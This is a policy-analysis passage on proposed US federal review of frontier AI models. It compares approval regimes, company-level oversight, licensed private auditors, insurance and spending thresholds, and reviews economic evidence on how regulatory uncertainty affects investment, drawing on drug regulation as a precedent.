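The rules OpenAI and Anthropic propose would apply to their competitors as well as to them. A company that already pays for extensive safety testing is at a disadvantage against one that skips it, and a legal duty removes that disadvantage. Amodei writes that Anthropic plans to spend substantial money supporting its proposals. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. Some people who want regulation are also suspicious. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for rejecting regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

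Anthropic's thresholds are some defence against the charge. They exempt developers with modest revenue and less than $1 billion in yearly research spending, so the heaviest duties would fall on companies roughly Anthropic's size. OpenAI says it wants to avoid needless barriers for start-ups, but it doesn't specify a threshold. Khan compares its proposed audits and evaluations to a "tollbooth" that a start-up would reach just as it tried to join the frontier.

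The companies could gain more from writing the tests than from the statute. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Khan argues that whoever defines that benchmark will define what counts as dangerous, even if a public agency publishes it. Developers have much of the expertise, so excluding them would produce worse tests. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them and leaving the final text to the agency.

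The companies can be self-interested and still be right about uncertainty. They are reliable sources on whether the 2026 arrangement disrupted their own plans, but less reliable on whether the statute they prefer would help a smaller rival. The existing arrangement also favours large developers, since they were the ones who saw the unpublished framework, and a published rule would remove that advantage.

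### Comparisons with other industries

None of the four proposals makes the broader claim that semiconductors, aerospace and medicines all grew under predictable rules and that AI could do the same, though that would be a natural extension of the case for a review. Amodei compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and Sexton compares it to cars, medicines and nuclear technology. ARI borrows from finance: the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of large banks, the board that oversees company auditors, and the regular reports that listed companies file. OpenAI discusses semiconductors as a strategic asset for the United States to protect, and cites the federal chip programme as a model for hiring staff quickly.

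Amodei and Sexton use their comparisons to show that the government already examines products that can kill people. Whether those examinations helped the industries attract investment is a separate question, and both writers give evidence against an overly optimistic answer. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation, and warns that without reform, AI-driven discoveries will overload the system.

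## The case that a review would add uncertainty, and the alternative of overseeing companies

Opponents of a standard review share many of its supporters' complaints about what happened in June 2026, but they doubt that giving an agency formal power over releases would help. They expect such an agency to give in to lobbyists and politicians, and to negotiate with each developer over what "safe enough" means. Some would prefer that the government oversee the companies that build frontier models rather than review individual releases.

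### Cato's case against an FDA for AI

The Cato Institute expects regulatory capture, politicisation and legal uncertainty from any office that decides when a model is safe enough to release. It points to the Food and Drug Administration, which it says could impose extra reviews on medicines for political reasons. Cato thinks an AI equivalent would probably punish companies the government disliked, and that the temptation would be especially strong because people use AI to express opinions.

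Yet Cato considers even this kind of agency more predictable than the 2026 arrangement. It argues that an established approval process has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, which "guarantees due process, provides a degree of predictability in outcomes" and allows Congress to supervise. Even a heavy-handed regime created by Congress would have to publish its reasons for restricting a model and let companies and scientists challenge them. Officials had no such duties in June, and Cato calls their informal scheme "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". It asks Congress for a statute with clear parameters that apply only to significant risks and with constitutional checks on the regulators.

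Cato's two claims about the FDA are in tension. If the agency can add reviews for political reasons, its procedures guarantee less than Cato suggests. But the procedures still make political punishment harder, because officials must write down a technical reason that a court can examine. Cato therefore objects to an approval regime, not to legislation itself. Cato does not say whether the statute it prefers would let officials block a release, the question that divides OpenAI from the other supporters of a review.

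Cato also reads too much into the Fable case when it says companies that refuse the government's voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic had taken part in testing before the launch and still lost its models, so the case is better evidence that cooperation gave a developer no protection.

### Why a reviewer might be hard to predict

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the White House science and technology office, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that this can happen without corruption, because officials tend to defer to developers, who know far more about a complex technology. Ball is one of the main advocates of private auditing as an alternative.

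If the largest developers captured the reviewing agency so that it always sided with them, they could easily predict its decisions, though it would be unfair to their rivals and might approve dangerous models. Ball worries more about capture by other industries. Universities, hospitals, banks, law firms and media companies could lose business to AI, and a central regulator would give them a single place to lobby for restrictions. They might demand, for example, that a licensed professional check any AI output that competes with the profession's work.

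This danger depends on what the law lets the agency consider. A regulator confined to biological weapons, hacking and similar catastrophic risks, as Anthropic proposes, would have no grounds for protecting lawyers from competition. But Congress could widen the agency's mandate later, and adding a task to an existing agency would be easier than creating a new agency.

Delay is a simpler risk. Ball gives the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls on AI chips that began in 2022. Both parties often supported the controls, but as of 2025 the bureau still lacked the money and modern computer systems to enforce them properly. If Congress similarly underfunded an approval agency, every model awaiting review would be delayed.

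The most fundamental objection to a review is that nobody has agreed what "safe enough" means. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written in late June, Ball complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. Supporters of a review can reply that a statute would force officials to write the requirements down, but officials can only write down what they know. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the dangerous properties of models as murky and contested. They argue that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se", because the safety of a widely used system depends on continuous monitoring and on the software around the model.

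Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, has a similar doubt about proposals to make developers evaluate internal models before using them to build more advanced ones. He considers the idea practical in principle but asks "who sets the criteria, and who decides whether a model is safe enough". Lorica says he is cautious about new regulation and thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely, but people who fear one also need an answer to his question.

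If Congress required approval without an agreed test, each application would become a negotiation. The developer would offer safeguards, officials would ask for more, and the outcome would depend partly on which people were negotiating. Frequent updates would mean more negotiations. Ball noted in 2025 that developers were already changing their models almost weekly, so an approval regime would have to define which changes produce a new model. A loose definition could let developers make a dangerous change without review, and a strict one would send routine fixes to the agency.

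These arguments are strongest against an approval regime. OpenAI's proposal has a hard deadline and no veto, so a vague standard or a shortage of staff could not hold a model back indefinitely.

Some critics would regulate harmful uses of AI instead. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, wants clear rules against specific kinds of misuse and suggests companies might check the identity of customers who seek the most sensitive capabilities. Developers would not face a review decision on each release, but this approach could shift the uncertainty to their customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs, banking and other services. An employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the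 advertisement. Stout's proposal is much narrower than the Texas bill, but he does not explain how legislators would keep it narrow.

### Whether large developers would gain

An unclear review would cause more uncertainty for small firms than for large ones, even if officials treated them all alike. Large developers have lawyers and staff in Washington, and they can learn how the process works over several submissions, but a start-up may have only one model and enough money for one attempt.

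Open-weight developers, whose models anyone can download, would also find it harder to pass a review that judged models by their safeguards, however clearly officials wrote the rules. Ball points out that users can often strip the safeguards from such a model with very little computing power, and that the developer usually cannot monitor what they do with it. Anthropic got Fable back on the market by adding a classifier, but an open-weight developer could not impose one on copies that people had already downloaded.

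Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies signed a letter in July warning policymakers against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, which they argued would undermine competition and drive users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). Microsoft and OpenAI also signed, as TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported. OpenAI had proposed mandatory federal testing of the most capable models the month before. The two positions are compatible if the testing does not apply to most open models. But because the best-known signatories are large companies, the letter is weak evidence of what a small developer would experience.

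The White House appears to have dealt with the problem by leaving open models out. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said the unpublished framework would exempt open models entirely. Developers cannot safely rely on an exemption they have not read. The exemption also may not last, because open models did not yet match the best American ones in August, and officials would have more reason to worry if those models caught up.

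Supporters of a review usually reply that Congress can set a threshold high enough to exempt small firms. How well this works depends on what the threshold measures. Suppose a law covers any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. In this invented example, a training run at the threshold costs $100 million today, and computing becomes 30% cheaper each year. After five years the same run costs 100 × 0.7⁵, or about $17 million, so the law covers companies with a sixth of the original budget. Critics raised this problem with California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, and legislators responded by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million.

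A threshold based on a company's total spending avoids this drift. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest $1 billion a year in AI research and development, which would exempt almost every start-up. But a fast-growing challenger would face its first review just as it began to compete with the leaders, and exempt start-ups that build products on another company's model would still lose service if officials withdrew that model.

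Congress also could not promise that the exemption for small firms would last. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities might spread to models well behind the frontier. Rules for the biggest companies would then be insufficient, and they admit they have no very good answer for other companies. A high threshold would therefore spare small firms most of the compliance cost but less of the uncertainty.

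### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose entity-based regulation, in which the rules apply to a company that meets a condition, such as the $1 billion spending threshold, and cover its activities as a whole. Their sample text applies to any developer that spent more than that amount on advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. A regulator could then examine how the company trains and tests models, protects its technical secrets, guards against sabotage by employees and uses its own AI internally.

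Ball and Ramakrishnan defend overseeing companies by arguing that frontier AI is more like banking than medicine. A medicine that has left the factory does not usually become riskier because of what the manufacturer does later, so it makes sense to approve the product. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank. Similarly, AI developers keep changing their models, and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them.

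Overseeing companies would be more predictable mainly because the law would no longer have to define what counts as a new model. A developer could report at regular intervals on the tests it had run and any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and report major decisions between those dates. The reporting dates would be known in advance, but the duty to report major decisions would bring back some of the vagueness. In the paper's version, that duty applies to decisions likely to involve "a substantial capability gain" or a substantial added risk of severe harm, and a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about what is substantial.

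A company might try to stay below the threshold by splitting its research spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for when to treat related companies as one. This would also be easy to spot because there are so few firms at the frontier.

Entity-based regulation can be strict. The paper lists options ranging from simple disclosure to the constant inspections and operating licences required of nuclear power plants, without choosing among them. A strict version could leave developers as dependent on officials as an approval regime would. Later proposals have tried to be more specific. For example, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain the process of developing and deploying models in ways that independent auditors can check.

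### How a private auditor would work

Independent verification organisations (IVOs), the licensed private auditors that the MONITOR Act relies on, could do this checking. Ball set out a detailed plan for them in 2025, when he was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea. Under his plan, a legislature would create a commission to license several competing auditors, each with technical expertise and demonstrated independence from industry. Each auditor would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose an auditor, apply for certification and then be audited once a year.

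Certification would be voluntary, and developers who obtained it would gain legal protection. People harmed by a customer's misuse of a model could not sue a certified developer for damages unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball argues that without this protection, judges and juries with no particular expertise would set the first safety standards through individual lawsuits, and that a single bad ruling could set the industry back by months.

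The auditor could withdraw legal protection from a developer that broke its standards. The commission would periodically audit the auditors and could revoke a negligent auditor's licence, which would end protection for every developer that auditor had certified. Ball intends this penalty to stop developers from choosing the most lenient auditor. The penalty would also create a new uncertainty, because a careful developer could suddenly lose protection through a failure at a rival that used the same auditor. Ball calls the penalty blunt and would reserve it for serious misconduct.

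Supporters of IVOs disagree about what the auditor should check. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets the safety outcomes and auditors verify whether AI systems achieve them. Fathom's opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, calls this an "independent crash test of the products themselves". By June 2026, Ball was proposing that auditors check each company against its own published safety framework, according to a summary by SmarterX.

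An audit is more predictable when developers write the framework they are audited against, because they know exactly what the auditor will look for, but they could pass by promising very little. Testing the model itself, as a crash test does for a car, would provide more information about safety, but someone would have to decide what counts as passing. Critics raise the same problem about a government review.

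*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors both verify a developer's claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would have secure access to non-public information, which few outside assessors have now. Altiorem's *Frontier AI auditing*, a summary of that paper, adds that current assessments are fragmented and often depend on limited access that the developer controls.

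The idea has made some progress in law. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Connecticut's pilot lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it from liability. A California bill that offered a fuller shield failed this session. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require audits of the largest developers.

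### Who pays the auditor

In most of these plans the developer chooses and pays its auditor. AI Frontiers argues that this gives auditors a financial reason to approve too readily, since a strict auditor may lose the client. Stout compares them to credit-rating agencies, which charge the companies whose debt they rate and gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. He also doubts that IVOs would reduce the government's role, because auditors would need licences and the power to demand confidential information and revoke certificates. The state would still be in charge and would have a new set of intermediaries to supervise.

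Ball's safeguards include making auditors' staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many of them come from the industry. These address employees' personal interests, but the auditor would still be paid by the company it audits. The threat of losing its licence gives an auditor a reason to be strict, though it may worry more about losing next year's contract. Charitable money could replace some of the fees, and Ball thinks philanthropists would be willing to pay.

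AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers would lose money if they judged a developer's risks badly. This is a better incentive, but insurers may lack the information to act on it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they cannot see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. The market for insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature. If no insurer would cover a frontier developer, or if premiums jumped from year to year, compulsory insurance would work like an unpredictable licensing requirement.

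Government-funded assessors would avoid both problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the June order the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, so this would improve the quality of a government review more than it would limit officials' discretion. The federation accepts that the extra step would take time and resources.

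### The uncertainty that would remain

Overseeing companies would help most with uncertainty about whether the rules apply and when a model can be released. If coverage depended on research spending, a company could tell early whether the rules applied, because it knows its budget long before it knows what its next model will be able to do. In Ball's version, an annual audit would not delay any particular release. A developer that failed the audit would lose its certificate and legal protection, but it could still launch on the date it had promised customers.

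The standard for passing would be only as clear as the document the auditor used. Competition might help a developer find an auditor whose rules suited it, but those rules could change quickly. Ball counts this flexibility as an advantage over government regulation. It may be one for safety, but it makes the rules less dependable for a company planning a two-year project.

Certified developers would face fewer lawsuits over customers' misuse, which would reduce some of the overlap. But they would remain liable under other laws, including those on civil rights and consumer protection, and the Commerce Department would keep its export controls.

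An annual audit also does not address an alarming model that appears between audits. Certifying that Anthropic was well managed would not have resolved officials' fear in June that foreign military users would obtain its models. Congress could pair the audits with a limited emergency power, such as ARI's 72-hour order, and bar officials from using export controls instead. Without those additions, a certified developer could still receive a letter giving it 90 minutes to withdraw a model.

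## Whether predictable regulation speeds investment

Economic theory predicts only under certain conditions that investors will hold back when they cannot foresee the rules, and the evidence from other industries is mixed. Supporters and opponents of a federal review both tend to assume that investors do hold back. Even a predictable rule speeds investment only if the project is still worth doing under it.

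### Why a firm might wait

Bernanke (1980) set out the basic argument in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*. He assumed that a firm cannot undo an investment and that waiting brings new information about whether the investment will be profitable. The firm's position resembles a financial option, because it can invest later but doesn't have to. Economists call the gain from postponing the "option value of waiting", and Dixit and Pindyck (1994) built a general theory of business investment around it.

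In an invented example, a project costs 100. Next year the government will choose between a lenient rule, under which the project pays 180, and a strict one, under which it pays 60. The firm thinks the two are equally likely. The average payoff is 120, so investing now is worth 120 − 100 = 20, but half the time the firm would lose 40. If it waits for the rule, it invests only under the lenient one and makes 80. An even chance of 80 is worth 40 next year, or 40 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 36 today at a discount rate of 10%. The firm therefore waits, even though the project already looks profitable.

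Small changes to the example reverse the decision.

| Situation | Value of investing now | Value of waiting a year | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of 180 or 60, known next year | 20 | 36 | Wait |
| Known payoff of 120 | 20 | 18 | Invest now |
| Known payoff of 60 | −40 | 0 | Never invest |
| Payoff of 180 or 60, but waiting halves it | 20 | 0 | Invest now |
| Payoff of 180 or 95, known next year | 37.5 | 36 | Invest now |

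A known payoff of 120 equals the average of 180 and 60, yet it leads the firm to invest a year earlier. This is the simplest form of the supporters' argument. If the known payoff is only 60, the firm never invests, which is what opponents fear. Leaving the rule uncertain gives a result between these two, because the firm invests a year late half the time and otherwise not at all.

A rule that speeds up investment may still leave the firm worse off. Waiting to see which rule is adopted is worth 36 to the firm, while a known payoff of 120 is worth only 20, because a firm that waits can invest if the rule is lenient and decline if it is strict. A company could therefore have good commercial reasons to oppose a moderate rule that would make it invest sooner.

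According to Bernanke, a firm should invest when delay would cost more than the chance that new information will show the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the example, a year's delay costs about 2, since a profit of 20 next year is worth about 18 today. The strict rule has a 50% chance of arriving and would mean a loss of 40, worth about 36 today, so the expected loss is about 18. The firm waits because this is far more than the cost of delay.

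The firm has a reason to wait only because the news might be bad. If the lenient rule paid 300 instead of 180, investing now would be worth 80 and waiting would be worth 91, so the firm would wait. Raising the payoff under the strict rule from 60 to 95 instead adds much less to the average payoff, but it makes the firm invest at once. For a federal review, this suggests that limiting the worst outcome, such as by setting a maximum length for an emergency order, could speed investment more than having a reviewer who is generous most of the time.

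Bernanke also points out that a firm has no reason to wait out uncertainty that is unlikely to shrink soon. This was partly the case under the ad hoc regime of 2026, when officials set no date for publishing a standard, so a developer could not expect to learn much by waiting. With a bill in Congress, a developer has something to wait for. In the example, a one-in-ten chance of learning the rule by the end of the year is enough to make waiting as good as investing now, if the firm would invest at that point even without learning it. A statute that left key definitions to an agency could therefore slow investment until the agency finished them, which can take years, as with the cyber-incident law that Khan cites.

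Waiting is much less attractive when rivals can move first. If delay halves the payoff, the firm receives only 90 even under the lenient rule, which is less than the project costs. Waiting stops being the better choice once delay reduces the payoff by a fifth. In models where several firms hold the same option, competition can reduce the value of waiting so much that they invest in barely profitable projects.

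Uncertainty can encourage research. Suppose the firm has to spend 10 on research now to be able to build the project next year. The opportunity to build is worth 36 today if the payoff could be 180 or 60, but only 18 if the payoff is known to be 120. A developer might therefore keep paying for experiments while it postpones a large product launch.

### How much investment falls when policy is uncertain

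Economists need a measure of policy uncertainty to test the theory. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) created the best-known index by counting articles in ten American newspapers that mention the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "Congress" or "regulation". They had people read about 12,000 articles, and an index based on the readers' judgements closely tracked the automated one. The index covers much more than regulation, including disputes over taxes, public spending and war.

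Baker and colleagues then compared firms in industries that depend on federal purchases with firms in industries that do not. They made the comparison within each quarter, so a shock that hit every firm equally could not explain the result. The index rose 135% between 2006 and 2012. For a firm that sells a quarter of its output to the federal government, a rise of that size is associated with a one-time fall of 0.68 percentage points in its quarterly investment rate, about a sixth of the median rate of 4.2%. Hiring also slowed, but the change in sales was not statistically significant. This fits the theory that uncertainty first discourages commitments that are costly to reverse and later affects current output.

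AI developers are not mainly government contractors, so the results for regulated industries matter more here. The financial sector sells almost nothing to the federal government, yet its firms invested less when newspapers wrote more about uncertain financial regulation. Estimates by Baker and colleagues imply that when such coverage doubles, a financial firm's investment rate falls by only about 0.14 percentage points. For health-care firms and uncertainty about health policy, the fall is about 0.8 points, but the government pays for much of American health care, so regulation explains only part of it.

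Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, applied the same newspaper-based approach to firms in general. They found that when policy uncertainty doubles, the average firm's quarterly investment rate falls by about 8.7%, according to Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017). The effect grows for four or five quarters and can last for eight, and firms then catch up on postponed projects. Gulen and Ion attribute almost a third of the 32% fall in capital investment around the 2008 financial crisis to policy uncertainty.

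They also found a stronger effect among firms whose investments are harder to reverse. This supports the theory, because a general loss of confidence would not obviously hit those firms hardest. Equitable Growth's *The unintended macroeconomic effects of U.S. climate policy uncertainty* similarly reports that firms cut both investment and research spending when climate policy became less predictable, with larger cuts at firms more exposed to climate change. The fall in research spending suggests that firms do not always treat research as a cheap way to keep their options open.

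Large firms may be an exception. *Economic Policy Uncertainty and Firm-Level Investment* (Kang, Lee and Ratti, 2013) covers about 2,700 listed American manufacturers from 1985 to 2010. Policy uncertainty reduced investment overall, especially at firms with volatile share prices, but it did not seem to affect the largest fifth of firms.

### Whether recessions explain the results

Policy uncertainty tends to be high when the economy is weak. In a recession, governments consider new policies and newspapers write about them, while firms invest less because they expect fewer customers. An index of policy uncertainty based on newspaper articles could therefore rise as investment falls, even if uncertainty had no effect on investment.

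Akey, Julio and Liu (2023), in *Endogenous Policy Uncertainty*, tested how uncertainty relates to corporate investment. They used past data on wages, prices, employment, industrial production, consumer sentiment and GDP to split twelve text-based measures of uncertainty into predicted and unexplained parts. For most measures, past economic conditions explained more than half of the variation. The unexplained part still rose around events such as the September 11 attacks and the 2011 dispute over the federal debt ceiling, so it seems to capture real uncertainty, but in most of their tests it had no effect on investment. The negative relationship between uncertainty and investment came entirely from the part that economic conditions explained.

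This is a serious problem for estimates that mainly compare one period with another, including the 8.7% figure. It also weakens Baker and colleagues' estimate that total American investment falls by about 6% at its lowest point after a rise in their index as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12. They warned against treating such estimates as causal. When they added a survey of consumer confidence to a similar model of industrial production, the estimated effect shrank by a third to a half.

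Baker and colleagues' comparison of firms within the same quarter is harder to dismiss, because a recession affects all the firms being compared. A recession could still hurt government contractors more than other firms, though they allowed for changes in federal purchases. The comparison also provides little evidence about the size of the effect across the whole economy, as the Cato Institute's summary of their work, *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, acknowledges.

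Elections offer a better test because their dates don't depend on the state of the economy. Candace Jens, a finance professor at Tulane University, studied 8,200 American firms between 1984 and 2008. Freeman Magazine, published by the university's business school, reports that firms cut capital spending by an average of 5% before an election for governor in their home state, and by as much as 15% when the race was close. This fits the theory, since a close race makes the outcome harder to foresee and a firm that waits knows when it will learn the result.

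Alfaro, Bloom and Lin (2018), in *The Finance Uncertainty Multiplier*, addressed the problem differently, using differences in how exposed firms were to swings in exchange rates, energy prices and policy. They still found that uncertainty reduced investment. Together, the studies make it likely that policy uncertainty delays some investment. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the 8.7% figure is not a reliable estimate for a federal AI review.

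### Firms that doubted a rule would last

The newspaper indexes combine many kinds of policy, whereas *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (Fabrizio, 2013) examines one, the requirement in many American states that electricity suppliers get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources. A wind farm built to meet this requirement can lose much of its value if the state drops the rule, so investors need to believe the rule will last.

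Fabrizio judged how reliable a state seemed by its record on a different policy, electricity restructuring. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed restructuring laws, and eight later repealed them. Her earlier presentation, *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2011), compared investment before and after states adopted renewable requirements. Average new renewable capacity rose by 176 megawatts a year (from 28 to 204) in states without a repeal, but by only 63 (from 45 to 108) in states with one.

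The states might have differed in other ways, but one of Fabrizio's checks makes this a less likely explanation. Firms in the states with a repeal responded weakly to demand from their own state's renewable requirement, but showed no such reluctance to meet demand from the wider region. They therefore seem to have doubted their own state's promises rather than the prospects for renewable power. The main weakness is that only eight states had repealed a restructuring law.

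If Fabrizio is right, investors judge a new rule partly by what the same government did with earlier ones, so the reversals of 2025 and 2026 would make them less likely to trust a new federal AI policy. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because the renewable requirements created much of the demand for the wind farms, whereas businesses would want AI models without any safety review. If a review ended, developers would still have their market and would no longer bear the cost of the review.

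Trade policy gives an unusually clear example of how an official power can discourage investment even if officials never use it. Before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, Congress could have ended its normal tariff treatment in any year, which would have steeply raised tariffs on Chinese exports, but it never did. In 2017, the economists Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão estimated that the end of this threat explained more than a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005. Exporters had mostly paid the lower tariffs all along, but after the threat ended they had more reason to invest in serving American customers. The same reasoning applies to the export controls that Commerce could still impose on a model that had passed its review.

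According to the abstract of *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, stable and credible policy may do more for investment than tax incentives or lower interest rates. Fabrizio's results support the emphasis on credibility, but they do not compare its effect with that of a tax incentive.

### Whether firms really behave as the theory predicts

Oil drilling fits the theory well because a company cannot undo a well but can usually delay drilling it. Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, compared drilling in Texas with traders' expectations of oil price volatility. When expected volatility rose, companies drilled less, and by about as much as would be optimal under the theory. He also calculated that a company would lose a significant amount of money by ignoring volatility.

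*Real Option Exercise* found that natural gas companies also responded to price volatility but systematically drilled too early, giving up much of the value of waiting. Firms may therefore recognise uncertainty and still delay less than they should in theory. In both cases the uncertainty was about prices, which companies can estimate from years of trading data, unlike the odds that officials will object to an AI model.

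A 2009 study by Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht found that some German electricity generators made large investments even though future rules under the European Union's emissions trading scheme were unclear. They wanted to secure scarce resources before competitors did, use assets they already had, or respond to pressure from politicians and the public. The first reason is similar to the invented example in which waiting halves the payoff. The study covered only a small number of companies, so it cannot show how common such investments were.

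Investors may also hurry if they expect the rules to get worse. *Feed-in Tariff Contract Schemes and Regulatory Uncertainty* models renewable energy investors who receive a guaranteed price for their electricity but face a possible cut in that price. In the model, investors are willing to invest sooner when the cut is more likely or larger. Similarly, an AI law that exempted models already on the market would give developers a reason to release models before it took effect, perhaps with less testing. A sudden rise in releases would therefore be poor evidence that the law had given developers confidence.

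### A settled rule that still reduced investment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, is an example of a costly rule that companies knew about well in advance. The EU adopted it in 2016 and began applying it in May 2018, which gave companies two years to prepare. In 2021, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in European and American technology companies before and after May 2018. After the law began to apply, European companies received fewer investments and less money relative to American ones.

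The comparison with American companies helps rule out a worldwide fall in technology investment as the explanation. It does not show how much of the relative decline came from compliance costs. The GDPR's text was public, but it uses flexible terms such as "legitimate interests", and in 2018 companies did not know how strictly regulators would enforce it. The result also covers only the short run, so investment may have recovered once companies understood the law better.

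Even so, the case shows that a published rule may still be unattractive. Gulen told Purdue University that uncertainty about regulators' decisions "can be just as damaging as making the wrong decision", but his research measures only the effect of uncertainty, so it cannot support a comparison with the effect of a bad rule. A start-up may be worse off under a review with clear requirements it cannot afford to meet than under an unclear one it has a good chance of avoiding.

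The GDPR is a closer precedent for AI start-ups than oil wells or wind farms, but it covers almost any company that handles Europeans' personal data, including very small ones. The thresholds in the Anthropic and ARI proposals would exempt nearly all start-ups at first. A fall in venture funding like the one in Europe therefore seems unlikely, unless investors expected their companies to grow past the thresholds or Congress to lower them.

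### Why AI spending rose despite policy uncertainty

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta raised their capital spending sharply in 2025 and planned further increases for 2026, largely to build data centres for AI. Together they were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year while the federal government replaced one AI policy with another and states passed their own laws. Policy uncertainty was therefore not enough to stop AI investment.

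But uncertainty may still have held back investment during the boom. Expected profits from AI also grew, and companies might have spent even more under settled rules. Bad economic news can raise policy uncertainty and lower investment at the same time, whereas rapid progress in AI can attract both investors and regulators. Many of the spending plans also came before the June 2026 directive against Fable, so they don't show how companies reacted to it.

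The theory suggests several reasons why data-centre spending might not respond much to a model review. A company that delays building may lose customers to a rival, or find that others have taken the available chips and electricity. Data centres can also be put to other uses. If officials hold back one model, its developer can use the same computers to run older models or train new ones, and a cloud company can rent them to someone else. A strict rule therefore costs the owner much less than the full price of the data centre.

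In *When Does Uncertainty Become Expansionary?*, Himounet, Serranito and Vauday (2026) studied sixteen American measures of uncertainty from 1990 to 2024. They argue that the effect of uncertainty on the economy depends on what people are uncertain about and how high uncertainty already is, and that some kinds may encourage investment. Uncertainty about how capable AI will become could well be one of these, since a company that doesn't invest may miss a very large gain. But uncertainty about whether officials will withdraw a finished model mainly adds to the possible losses.

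### Which AI investors would respond

A more predictable review would probably change the leading developers' total spending least. They compete closely, and a delay of a few months can use up a large part of a model's commercial life. The largest manufacturers in the study by Kang and colleagues also showed no visible response to policy uncertainty. That finding fits Alphabet or Microsoft better than OpenAI or Anthropic, which have relied heavily on outside investors. For all these developers, a predictable review would more likely affect particular decisions, such as when to launch a model or how much computing capacity to reserve for its customers. A developer cannot recover the cost of training a model that officials keep off the market, so its spending on training is more exposed than its spending on data centres.

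Entrants are less able to absorb a mistake. Alfaro and colleagues found that firms with limited access to finance cut investment more than others when uncertainty rose. Venture investors can protect themselves by paying in stages. An early investment in an AI start-up is then something like the research spending in the example above, because it costs relatively little and keeps open the chance of a larger investment later. Regulatory uncertainty should therefore matter most when the start-up needs money for its first frontier-scale training run, because investors must then commit a large sum shortly before a possible review. Clear tests and a firm deadline could help at that point, provided the start-up could afford to meet them.

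Business customers may have the most to gain from predictability. A hospital or bank that builds a model into its software pays for integration, staff training and legal checks, and cannot recover that money if the model becomes unavailable. Unless its competitors are adopting AI quickly, it may lose little by waiting six months. It can also reduce the risk by designing its software to work with several models, though this adds to the cost.

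A deadline for the decision before release lets a developer know when it can start selling, but these customers worry more about losing a model they already use, as Fable's customers did in June. Bernanke's point about bad news applies here because the customer's decision depends on how likely a withdrawal is and how much damage it would do. A faster decision before release would reduce neither, but a review that made withdrawals rarer would help, as would a rule that gave existing customers time to switch before a non-emergency withdrawal took effect.

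## Medicines and medical devices: approval with published tests and deadlines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to keep new drugs off the American market since 1938, and it has reviewed medical devices since 1976. In recent decades it has adopted deadlines, published its criteria for some products and moved others to a lighter review. Economists have measured the effects of these changes. Deadlines and published criteria mostly shortened the wait. They did less to stop officials from changing their minds about what evidence was good enough, as several drug companies found in 2025.

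### From the first trial to a decision

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. It may begin the trial 30 days later unless the agency objects, but it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it.

Trials usually run in three phases. *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern, 2014) gives their typical sizes. Phase 1 looks for side effects in 20 to 80 people. Phase 2 tests the drug's effectiveness in up to a few hundred people. Phase 3 involves hundreds of people, sometimes as many as 3,000, enough to confirm that the drug is safe and effective in different groups and at different doses.

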